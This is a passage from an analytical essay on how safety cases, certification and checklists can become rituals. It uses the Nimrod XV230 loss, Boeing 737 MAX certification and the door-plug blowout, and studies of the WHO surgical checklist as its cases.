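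*Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* reports that the ministry lost the RAF's post of Chief Engineer, full airworthiness audits and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety, which had carried out the 1998 review. The ministry also removed a tier of senior oversight above Baber, who told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned". At the same time, he had to deliver savings, support two wars and keep an old fleet in service beyond its planned retirement because its replacement was late. Without that delay, XV230 would probably not have been flying in September 2006.

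Pressure of this kind can easily produce a ritual, because a missed savings target shows up within the year and a poor safety case is exposed only if an aircraft burns. One former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but that by 2004 promotion depended on controlling costs. Haddon-Cave treated the pressure as a partial explanation, not an excuse. He did not condemn the 1998 reforms as a whole, since he thought military procurement had badly needed them.

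### Twelve faults, four mechanisms

The Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of a common problem. Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, which fall into four groups according to how they defeat a safety case's purpose.

| What goes wrong | Faults on Haddon-Cave's list |
|---|---|
| Readers cannot find the danger | Bureaucratic length; obscure language; equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards; cost out of proportion to the risk |
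| The writers do not know the aircraft as crews fly it | Routine outsourcing; too little input from operators and maintainers; "archaeology" in decades-old design documents; neglect of aging |
| The conclusion comes first | Writing for compliance only; arguing that the aircraft is safe instead of asking why it might not be |
| Nobody corrects the result | Audits of the process instead of the substance; documents that stay on the shelf |

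Money helps explain several of these problems. As Haddon-Cave describes it, consultants produced long documents partly to justify their invoices and to give the reports a "thud factor". Some consultants may never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about, and in some firms secretaries put the documents together. The length protected the contents from scrutiny, because a busy officer was unlikely to read them to the end.

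Diagrams can have the same effect. Many safety cases use goal-structured notation, a chart that breaks a top claim, such as "the system is safe", into smaller claims and links each to its evidence. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose warnings Haddon-Cave passed on to the nuclear engineers, describes how a box in such a chart can state that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and cite the hazard log, even though the log is less clear-cut. In 2004, such a box for the Nimrod would have cited a log in which 40% of the hazards were still open.

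Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London, had already heard similar criticisms of railway companies' safety cases. Witnesses told him that the documents were bureaucratic and that companies wrote them to satisfy the regulations. An assistant chief inspector of railways called the use of outside consultants to write them "completely ineffective". A former inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, when work on the Nimrod safety case started and the ministry was about to make safety cases compulsory.

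The problem has persisted since both inquiries. Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are 400 to 800 pages long and that very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

### What the ministry accepted and what it refused

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but have the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and repair the aircraft. He said they should be short, easy to read and in proportion to the risk. He also wanted to call them "Risk Cases", to remind everyone to manage risk rather than assume safety. He defined a Risk Case as "reasonable confirmation" that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which is a much more modest claim than that the aircraft is safe.

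Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator to enforce all this, and the ministry set it up on April 1, 2010 as the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations.

*MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, by the MAA External Audit Panel, a group of outsiders who examined the new regulator in 2012, describes the recommendations the ministry refused. The ministry kept the name "safety case", arguing that a new one would cause confusion. It would not create a single professional body for safety experts, because it preferred to work with existing ones. It also declined to rename its "Director General Change" the "Director General Stability". The most substantial refusal concerned the authorities in each service that release an aircraft for use. Haddon-Cave wanted them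 inside the regulator, but the ministry left them with the services and had the regulator check their work.

A count of 80 out of 84 slightly overstates the agreement, because the ministry accepted some recommendations only "in principle" and then changed them. Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case. The ministry instead gave ownership to "duty holders", senior officers responsible for flight safety in their commands, and the regulator audits them. This seems defensible, since a regulator that owned the document would be auditing its own work. The ministry also kept relying on industry for the initial design safety case, although BAE Systems' part of the Nimrod document was the kind of industry work Haddon-Cave wanted to end.

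The 2012 panel marked many recommendations "completed" because the MAA had issued a regulation that covered them. It also interviewed duty holders and looked at a sample of audits. But the panel said it had not looked in detail at whether safety cases had become shorter and more consistent, which was the question most relevant to the Nimrod case.

### Was the Review right?

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) admits to failings in how the company applied its own procedures and apologizes "unreservedly" for them. It does not address the charge that the company deliberately withheld the number of open hazards. The company added, in an e-mail quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*, that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined". That is strictly true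 because the wreckage is gone, but Britain's civilian air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center both confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's own inquiry. Hazard H73 was also open in 2004, regardless of what caused the crash two years later.

BAE Systems' chairman, Dick Olver, was less contrite. Asked about the Review after a lecture on ethical leadership, he replied that only 19 of the company's officials had been interviewed for it, according to *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009) by the Campaign Against Arms Trade, which campaigns against the company. Even taken at face value, his remark is much more relevant to how fairly Haddon-Cave judged individuals than to what was in the reports.

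Another complaint is that Haddon-Cave blamed the wrong people. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, argues that the decay began with a supply policy that the RAF adopted in 1987 and issued in January 1988. On this account, Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of the earlier date and chose 1998, so the senior officers of the intervening decade escaped criticism. The page also argues that Baber should have inherited a safety case that his predecessors had kept up to date, and that he did more than they had by commissioning one.

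The page is anonymous and calls its own evidence "irrefutable", which are both reasons to be wary of it, but the Review contains some support for an earlier date. In July 1998, the reviewers reported too few staff and declining experience, and noted that flight safety surveys over the previous two years had found the same. The cuts that followed that summer's defense review came too late to have caused those shortages, though this does not show that the 1987 policy did. The earlier date would change who deserves blame, and Haddon-Cave singled out ten people for significant criticism. It would make little difference to the explanation of how three organizations passed a document that two of them had not properly read.

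Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more fundamental objection. She argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer asked to argue that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons why it is safe, and better management will not cure this because the bias lies in the task. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss of XV230.

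The design flaws dated from between 1969 and 1989, before any safety case existed, so the safety case did not make the aircraft dangerous. It could have contributed by giving false comfort, and Haddon-Cave agrees that it did. He says that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous". His complaint that they were self-fulfilling prophecies is close to Leveson's diagnosis, but they disagree about the solution. Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as "invaluable" when people use them properly.

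The history of H73 partly supports both sides. The safety case method identified the fatal hazard, which 30 years of successful flying had not done. But the people using the method left the hazard unassessed and, when they had to choose a rating, chose the one that fitted their belief about the aircraft. Evidently, a safety case can alert its authors to a danger without making them take it seriously.

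Some engineers think the format can be repaired. Haddon-Cave endorsed advice from John McDermid and Kelly at York that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they are not. Kelly adds that this requires a second person skilled enough to attack the argument, who is often missing. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* objects to treating safety cases and detailed rules as alternatives, because regulators often use both. Detailed rules did not prevent the Nimrod's design flaw, though. According to the anonymous post in *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, putting the hot-air system so close to the fuel system breached the airworthiness standard AvP 970. Either nobody recognized the problem in the late 1960s or the ministry accepted it as an exception, and the aircraft flew for many years without complying.

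One disaster cannot settle whether safety cases do more good than harm. People study the Nimrod safety case because the aircraft exploded, and nobody writes a 500-page review of one that prevented an accident by leading an engineer to move a pipe. *Safety Cases*, a 2020 paper by researchers in the field, asks how, when and to what extent the method works, and what kinds of study could show this. These basic questions were still open after regulators had relied on the method for decades, and AI developers have now begun to adopt it. Until such studies exist, Leveson's argument is a plausible account of a bias, and Haddon-Cave's confidence is the judgment of someone who has seen the method fail and thinks he knows why.

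### The regulator since 2010

After the accident, the RAF suspended air-to-air refueling of the Nimrods and stopped using some of their hot-air systems without waiting for the Review (AIN, 2008). It was harder to build a regulator that would notice the next hazard like H73 before an accident.

The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) has real powers on paper. It writes the rules for military flying, audits the commands that fly and convenes the inquiries into accidents. Its *Regulatory Article (RA) 4955* (2014, last updated May 2026) requires a corrective action plan from anyone who receives its audit findings on the continuing upkeep of aircraft. An external audit found in 2012 that the MAA had never had its full complement of staff. In 2014 another external panel judged it effective and fit for purpose.

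The MAA External Audit Panel (2017) examined the regulator more closely. Nine civilian and military specialists, some from France and Germany, spent five days on interviews and documents and watched the first day of one audit. They called the MAA "respected and largely effective", and everyone they questioned said they could not operate properly without it. This is good evidence that military aviators took the regulator seriously, but weaker evidence that the audits found hidden dangers, since the panel saw only part of one audit.

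Some of the panel's worries echoed Haddon-Cave's. Some people in the commands were relying on the MAA as a "goalkeeper" to stop whatever they missed, much as the project team had relied on QinetiQ. The panel wanted more emphasis on safety outcomes and less on "serving the processes themselves". It asked the MAA to check whether its audits struck the right balance between examining the commands' safety management systems and verifying for itself that the protections worked. It also suggested the MAA consider unannounced audits.

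In November 2016 the RAF in effect grounded its Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious faults in the wiring. Aerossurance cites press reports that wires under the floor were arcing and that the fire blankets were not fireproof. Ten years after XV230, an inspection had found a fire risk in another aging aircraft before anyone died. When the panel visited in June 2017, the MAA's staff knew about safety problems with the Sentry and another aircraft, the Tutor, and were working on them. But the database meant to help them decide where to look still showed no evidence of any problem with either.

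## What went wrong when Boeing employees certified Boeing aircraft?

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX. Delegated certification of this kind can keep much of the checking inside one company, whereas three organizations handled the Nimrod's safety case. Two of the new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

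### Employees who sign for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives an airliner three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's ability to reproduce it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each finished aircraft. The FAA has delegated authority to Boeing in all three areas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

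To get a design approved, the company must submit analyses and test results to show that, for example, a flight-control computer meets a regulation. Someone must then confirm that it does. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), that person can be a Boeing employee. These delegates approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts. The FAA regards them as legally distinct from Boeing while they do this work, and it can reverse their decisions or withdraw the delegation.

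Private individuals have helped federal agencies examine aircraft since the 1920s. The FAA set up Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) in 2005 and granted it to Boeing in 2009. Under ODA, the company holds the authority delegated by the FAA and manages the employees who exercise it. Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing, wrote in 2021 that this structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence" (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

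Won's office had 47 staff, of whom 25 were engineers or technical project managers, while Boeing's delegated organization had 1,500 employees, according to figures from the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021). That is 60 Boeing employees for each FAA engineer or project manager, and the FAA's engineers also had their own certification work to finish on schedule.

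Boeing surveyed its delegates in 2016, at the height of the work on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) includes the survey, which a whistleblower gave to investigators. Some delegates also had conflicting duties. One engineer told the Senate Commerce Committee that he had to both prepare General Electric engines for certain tests and conduct those tests for the FAA.

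### How MCAS got through

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. If the pilots corrected the movement, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed the nose down again, for as long as the sensor gave the same reading. A faulty sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, the nose went down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to bring it back up.

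In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of Boeing's delegates knew about the test, but Democratic staff of the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to disclose it.

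In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. They warned in the minutes that emphasizing it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate concurred. The description mattered because the FAA relied on manufacturers to identify which changes from an older model were significant. The inspector general found that Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified it as safety-critical.

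A delegate asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In 2016 a delegate raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about whether pilots could cope with repeated activation. These concerns were valid and came well before the aircraft carried passengers. Colleagues dismissed some of them and investigated others poorly, and the delegate did not take them to the FAA.

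In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign of MCAS that let it move the stabilizer further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. FAA test pilots knew about the redesign by that summer, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to other FAA staff but played down its significance.

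In September 2016, the FAA delegated certification of the flight-control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. In a January 2017 email published by the House Transportation Committee, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to delete MCAS from a draft document on pilot training. The FAA certified the aircraft on March 8, 2017.

Concealment explains only part of what went wrong. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud in 2022. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, as NASA had in its launch decisions before Challenger. The FAA staff who most needed to understand MCAS were not examining it, so they would probably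 have approved the aircraft whether the software used one sensor or two.

### Between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts studied the risk from MCAS. In late November 2018 they estimated that it would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the rate the agency accepts for airliners. They also estimated that without new software, the design would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already ordered airlines to adopt a procedure for repeated nose-down commands. It wanted Boeing to redesign the software, but let the MAX keep flying in the meantime.

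In January 2019 FAA staff began to question Boeing in detail. They concluded that Boeing's safety assessment did not explain MCAS well enough for an independent reviewer to fully understand how it worked. Managers were still reviewing the staff's report when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on March 10, and they never finalized it because they considered it "overtaken by events". The staff's conclusion did depend on the facts, but it led to no change before the crash. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after this second crash, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

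### Was delegation to blame?

In January 2020, a Special Committee set up by the Secretary of Transportation judged the FAA's certification process effective and supported delegation. It also concluded that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have made it safer.

The FAA has good practical reasons to delegate. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 staff to oversee about 1,600 manufacturers. It could hardly examine every part of every design, and its engineers would usually know less about a Boeing computer than the people who built it. The FAA says delegating routine tasks lets its specialists concentrate on new technology and the systems most important to safety.

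The FAA delegated MCAS even though the software was new and could crash the aircraft. Lack of expertise does not explain the failure well, because Boeing's delegates had the expertise. One of them identified the single-sensor problem, but the knowledge stayed inside the company. Some of it was easy to understand. Even an FAA official who could not design a flight computer could have seen the problem with a 10-second response where the guidelines assumed four. When FAA staff finally asked detailed questions, they found serious gaps in Boeing's assessment, although by then they knew where to look because of a crash.

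Delegation was only part of the problem. FAA officials, not delegates, agreed to take MCAS out of the manual. The House Transportation Committee also describes FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 49% of the FAA safety employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns. If the FAA had employed every certifier but still let Boeing decide which changes were significant, it could easily have missed MCAS.

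The evidence supports the criticism that Boeing strongly influenced what the FAA looked at, and that delegates could keep a serious worry inside the company without necessarily breaking any rule. This is narrower than the common criticism that Boeing regulated itself. Much of the evidence is in the final reports of the House committee and the inspector general, which were published after the Special Committee reported. But an international review had already pointed to the problem in October 2019, when it recommended that the FAA get involved earlier in new designs and that delegates be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

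### New rules and old supervisors

In October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation. Congress repealed those provisions in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act also prohibited putting undue pressure on delegates or giving them conflicting duties, and required manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling risks across a company.

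The pressure did not stop at once. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that both included allegations of undue pressure on delegates or interference with them, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In an FAA survey that summer, 35% of the Boeing employees surveyed cited conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*.

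The percentage is imprecise because it represents only about 11 people. The FAA had questioned just 32 of about 1,400 delegates, according to Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues*. The delegates' accounts are more informative. One had to explain to a manager "why I can't approve something" and indicated that the company then shopped around for another delegate, CBS News reported in *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. If a company can do that, one delegate's refusal may delay an approval without preventing it.

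The 2020 act also ordered an outside review of Boeing's delegation and safety culture. A panel of experts from government, unions, universities and other aviation companies read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and drew on seven surveys and over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Several findings compare what Boeing had introduced with what its employees experienced.

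| What Boeing introduced | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| New supervisors for delegates, separate from the design engineers | Some delegates had little or no contact with them and still reported to their old supervisors |
| Protection for delegates against retaliation | Fewer opportunities for retaliation, but pay and furlough rankings still left room for it |
| A confidential portal for reporting concerns | Employees doubted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers, whose reports did not always reach the safety system |
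| Safety management training for all employees | Boeing counted who had finished the training but did not measure competence |
| Measures to help delegates make sound decisions | Boeing supplied no figures on whether they worked |

Boeing had changed the reporting lines "on paper", but people carried on as before with their old supervisors, which is an example of policy-practice decoupling. The training figures look more like means-ends decoupling. Employees took the courses, but a count of completions doesn't measure whether anyone learned to recognize a hazard.

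The panel thought Boeing's safety manuals were formatted to satisfy the regulators' requirements and left the average employee unsure what to do. When Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023, the only description of the changes was "Major Rewrite". Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual incentive award for 2022.

The panel did find improvements. The reorganization had reduced opportunities for interference, and the training had moved from academic lessons to realistic scenarios. A program that taught employees to explain safety management to their work groups also seemed to be succeeding. Some of the gaps may therefore have existed because the reform was unfinished. The panel relied mostly on interviews and put the burden of proof on Boeing, so missing data counted against the company even if a change had worked. But one might have expected Boeing, which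 made these changes after 346 deaths, to check whether they were working.

Most of the panel's 53 recommendations would have been easy to understand and inexpensive to try. The panel wanted Boeing to measure the effect of the new reporting lines and to consider excluding the supervisors who set delegates' pay from the annual audits of the delegates' work. It gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan. It also criticized FAA managers for sometimes making agreements with Boeing that overruled delegates and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them.

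### Four missing bolts

On January 5, 2024, seven weeks before the panel's report came out, a door plug blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The door-sized plug filled an opening for an emergency exit that the operator, Alaska Airlines, did not need.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, concluded in June 2025 that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug so that others could repair damaged rivets, and that somebody had put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection when the plug went back in, but nobody made the record. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of this process. It also found that the FAA's surveillance and audits had failed to make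 Boeing fix repeated problems in that process.

A missing record is hard to catch by checking paperwork, because the file for this aircraft looked much like the file for one whose door plug had never been moved. An inspector would have had to look at the bolts, which the cabin wall covered once the aircraft was complete. The FAA had taken over airworthiness approvals for the MAX from Boeing in 2019, but it still cleared this aircraft for delivery.

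The FAA then spent six weeks auditing production of the MAX. FAA audits of Boeing can find problems such as debris on the factory floor, untrained staff and parts that do not match the design, according to a staff memo from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 product audits, and that Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, had failed 7 of 13. These auditors were evidently willing to record failures. But if conditions in the factory were that poor, oversight before the accident should have found more of the problems.

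The FAA also capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Unlike a new manual, this remedy meant Boeing would lose sales until it satisfied the regulator. The cap had little direct effect at first, because Boeing built fewer than 38 a month for most of 2024. It started to matter in 2025, when production recovered and Boeing needed the FAA's consent to exceed the cap.

In May 2024 Boeing gave the FAA an improvement plan that included measures such as hours spent on rework and the number of unfinished jobs that moved down the line with an aircraft. These track factory work more directly than a count of completed courses does. The missing bolts resulted from this kind of rework, so a sustained fall in the figures would be some evidence that the factory had changed. Managers could still lower the figures by recording less of the rework, just as workers failed to record removing the door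 plug.

### Boeing gets its authority back

Boeing lost the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but the FAA never withdrew the company's delegation as a whole. The FAA renewed the authorization in 2022 for three years instead of five, Aviation Week reported in *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*, and renewed it for another three in 2025.

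In September 2025 the FAA began to return Boeing's right to certify its own jets as airworthy, letting Boeing and government inspectors take weekly turns. On July 17, 2026, it announced that Boeing could again certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing's delegates and the government's inspectors had been reaching similar findings. By then the production cap had risen to 47 aircraft a month.

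Having Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors take weekly turns was a reasonable experiment. If the two groups inspected comparable aircraft and the delegates had been overlooking defects that the FAA caught, the delegates should have reported fewer defects. But they knew that the FAA was comparing them, and may have been more careful than they will be once the comparison ends. Two groups can also agree because they miss the same defects, and the FAA itself had approved an aircraft with missing bolts. A backcheck, in which a second inspector examines the same aircraft without knowing the first result, would have been a stronger test.

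FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford argued that the change would let government inspectors focus on finding defects earlier in production. This makes sense after the door-plug accident, because an inspector on the assembly line might see bolts that the finished cabin hides. Whether the change improves safety will depend on whether the FAA moves those inspectors and what they do when they find a problem.

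None of this would have stopped MCAS, because an airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, and the approved design of the two aircraft that crashed included MCAS. Reform of design approval has been slower. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation's inspector general still counted two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open. One was to update the rule for changed products, under which Boeing had added MCAS to an aircraft first certified in 1967. The other was to make the FAA group that evaluates pilot training, which had let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual, formally document its approvals.

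## Do checklists and audits help when they are done by rote?

Surgery can show how often a routine check prevents harm, which the Nimrod and 737 MAX cases cannot, because hospitals operate on enough patients for researchers to compare deaths and complications with and without the check. Results for the best-known surgical checklist range from a drop in deaths of almost half to no detectable benefit. Much of the dispute over these results is about whether the surgical teams were really using the checklist.

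### Eight hospitals and a province

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud at three points. At "sign in", before the anesthetic, a nurse and an anesthetist confirm details such as the patient's identity and any known allergy. At "time out", before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At "sign out", a nurse confirms that the count of needles and sponges is complete.

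Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from a rural district hospital in Tanzania to large city hospitals in Toronto, London and Seattle. They recorded outcomes for one group of patients before introducing the checklist and for a second group in the same operating rooms afterward.

Governments acted quickly on the results. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report their checklist use publicly. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked each hospital when it had adopted a checklist, then compared the three months before that date with the three months after.

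| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant.

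### Why the results differ

Atul Gawande argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to settle the matter. Gawande is a surgeon who helped develop the checklist and worked on the 2009 study. He points out that a fifth of the Ontario operations were eye surgery, which almost never kills anyone, and that the 9% fall in deaths came close to statistical significance.

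He is partly right about deaths. If the checklist had cut deaths by 47%, as it seemed to in the eight hospitals, about 400 patients would have died in Ontario's second period, but about 690 did. A rough calculation from the published rates puts the true change between a fall of almost a fifth and a tiny rise, which allows for a modest benefit but not a halving. For complications, which are more common, the same calculation rules out a fall of more than about 5%, at least in the first three months.

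Urbach and his colleagues attribute the difference to weaknesses in the earlier research. They say studies that compare patients before and after a change tend to exaggerate its benefit, because other things change too. They also doubted that any checklist could halve deaths, since an earlier study by Gawande himself had suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half. In the 2009 study, each hospital had a local investigator leading the project and had just been told about its own shortcomings, and either could have improved care without a checklist. But the Ontario study used the same before-and-after design, so the design alone cannot explain why the results differ.

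One of their criticisms, that counting only patients with a completed checklist biases the results, does not apply to the 2009 study, because Haynes and colleagues enrolled patients consecutively, whether or not the team completed every step. Leaving out the other patients would make the checklist look more effective than it is, since hospitals tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

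How safe a hospital was to begin with may also matter. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research and quality, notes that Ontario's rates before the checklist were already similar to those that earlier studies had found after hospitals adopted it, and suggests that checklists may do little once rates are below some threshold. Many of the checklist's items were already routine in Canada, where hospitals had monitored patients' oxygen levels during surgery for decades.

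The fourth explanation, and the most relevant to ritual, comes from the physician Lucian Leape. In an editorial quoted in *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he argued that the checklist probably failed because the teams did not use it. Hospitals had reported 98% compliance, but Leape wrote that "gaming is universal" and that whoever keeps the record will make sure every box has a tick.

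### What observers saw in operating rooms

In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. Often, a nurse on the surgical team decided whether the team had completed it. Nobody seems to have checked these figures by watching operations, but observers elsewhere have found large gaps between recorded and actual use.

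Gawande writes that British hospitals almost universally reported adopting the surgical safety checklist, but observers found that teams followed its critical elements in 9% of cases. Colorado's hospitals also described the checklist as standard practice. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports 854 observations by trained observers at ten of these hospitals. Compliance fell short and varied between surgical specialties.

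A checklist step can be accurately recorded as done even when the team skipped many of its items. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit*, a study by Vogts and colleagues, found that teams carried out the sign-in in 99% of cases and the time-out in 94%. But on average they covered only 56% of the sign-in items and 69% of the time-out items. They carried out the sign-out in just 2% of cases.

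None of this proves that Ontario's teams did the same. Still, 99% compliance would be remarkable compared with the results at the eight hospitals in the 2009 study, which had a researcher on site and management's support. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps there, such as giving antibiotics on time and counting sponges, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%.

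### Later evidence

If half-hearted use explains Ontario's result, places that worked harder at the checklist should have done better, and some did. Gawande cites a program at 74 American veterans' hospitals that gave teams a day of training and cut deaths by 18% compared with a control group. Deaths there took three months to start falling, and the Ontario study covered only three months. An 18% reduction is also just about consistent with Ontario's figures.

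Scotland spent several years introducing the checklist, with a local champion at every hospital. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, summarizes a 2019 study by Ramsay and colleagues of Scottish hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. The death rate among surgical patients fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely to explain the change. The comparison does not isolate the checklist's effect, however, because Scotland introduced it as part of a wider safety program.

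Even when hospitals put effort into the checklist, outcomes have not always improved. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which hospital staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. The death rate among its 6,935 patients went from 0.9% to 1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Infections after colorectal surgery roughly halved, but infections overall barely changed. A British study of 965 orthopedic patients found small, statistically insignificant falls in deaths and complications. Both studies were too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths, so they are stronger evidence against the most optimistic claims than against the checklist itself.

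The surgical checklist probably reduces harm, but by much less than half, and most of the benefit probably depends on how teams use it. Ontario comes closest to a large trial of a mandatory checklist. The government required hospitals to use it and they reported near-perfect compliance, but complication rates did not change.

### Safety work and the safety of work

In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to workplace inspectors, the Australian safety researchers David Provan and Drew Rae (2020) describe this gap by distinguishing "the safety of work" from "safety work". The safety of work depends on where people do a job, who is with them, how they do it and what tools they have. Safety work is everything an organization does in the hope of improving those conditions, such as risk assessments, training sessions, safety cases and injury statistics.

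Safety work can only help through a chain of causes. A written procedure for working on a roof protects a roofer only if the roofer reads it, remembers it and then works differently. Any of these steps can fail, and the organization may never notice, because it has other reasons to keep writing procedures. Rae lists three: to show outsiders that the organization is safe, to show its own people that it cares, and to keep the management system running. Like managers, inspectors are tempted to rely on safety work, because the safety of a job changes by the hour and the job is often done out of sight. Rae mentions road crews so hard to find that even their own company has to phone the supervisor before inspecting them. So regulators check the safety work instead, which is close to Power's explanation of why auditors turn to paperwork.

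Rae and his colleagues call safety work "safety clutter" when it loses its connection to the safety of work. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from across Australian construction, including contractors, regulators and union representatives, about the clutter they saw. One described work procedures that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Because nobody read them, companies added a short card covering the same hazards for workers to fill in before each task, but kept the long procedures. Another described a company that could track its vehicles in real time but still made drivers complete a journey form that the tracking had made unnecessary. A contractor complained of four or five outside auditors a year, each with a different idea of what the company's safety system should contain.

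These are opinions, and people who find a form pointless are not always right. Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter. Some of it may protect people in ways its users cannot see.

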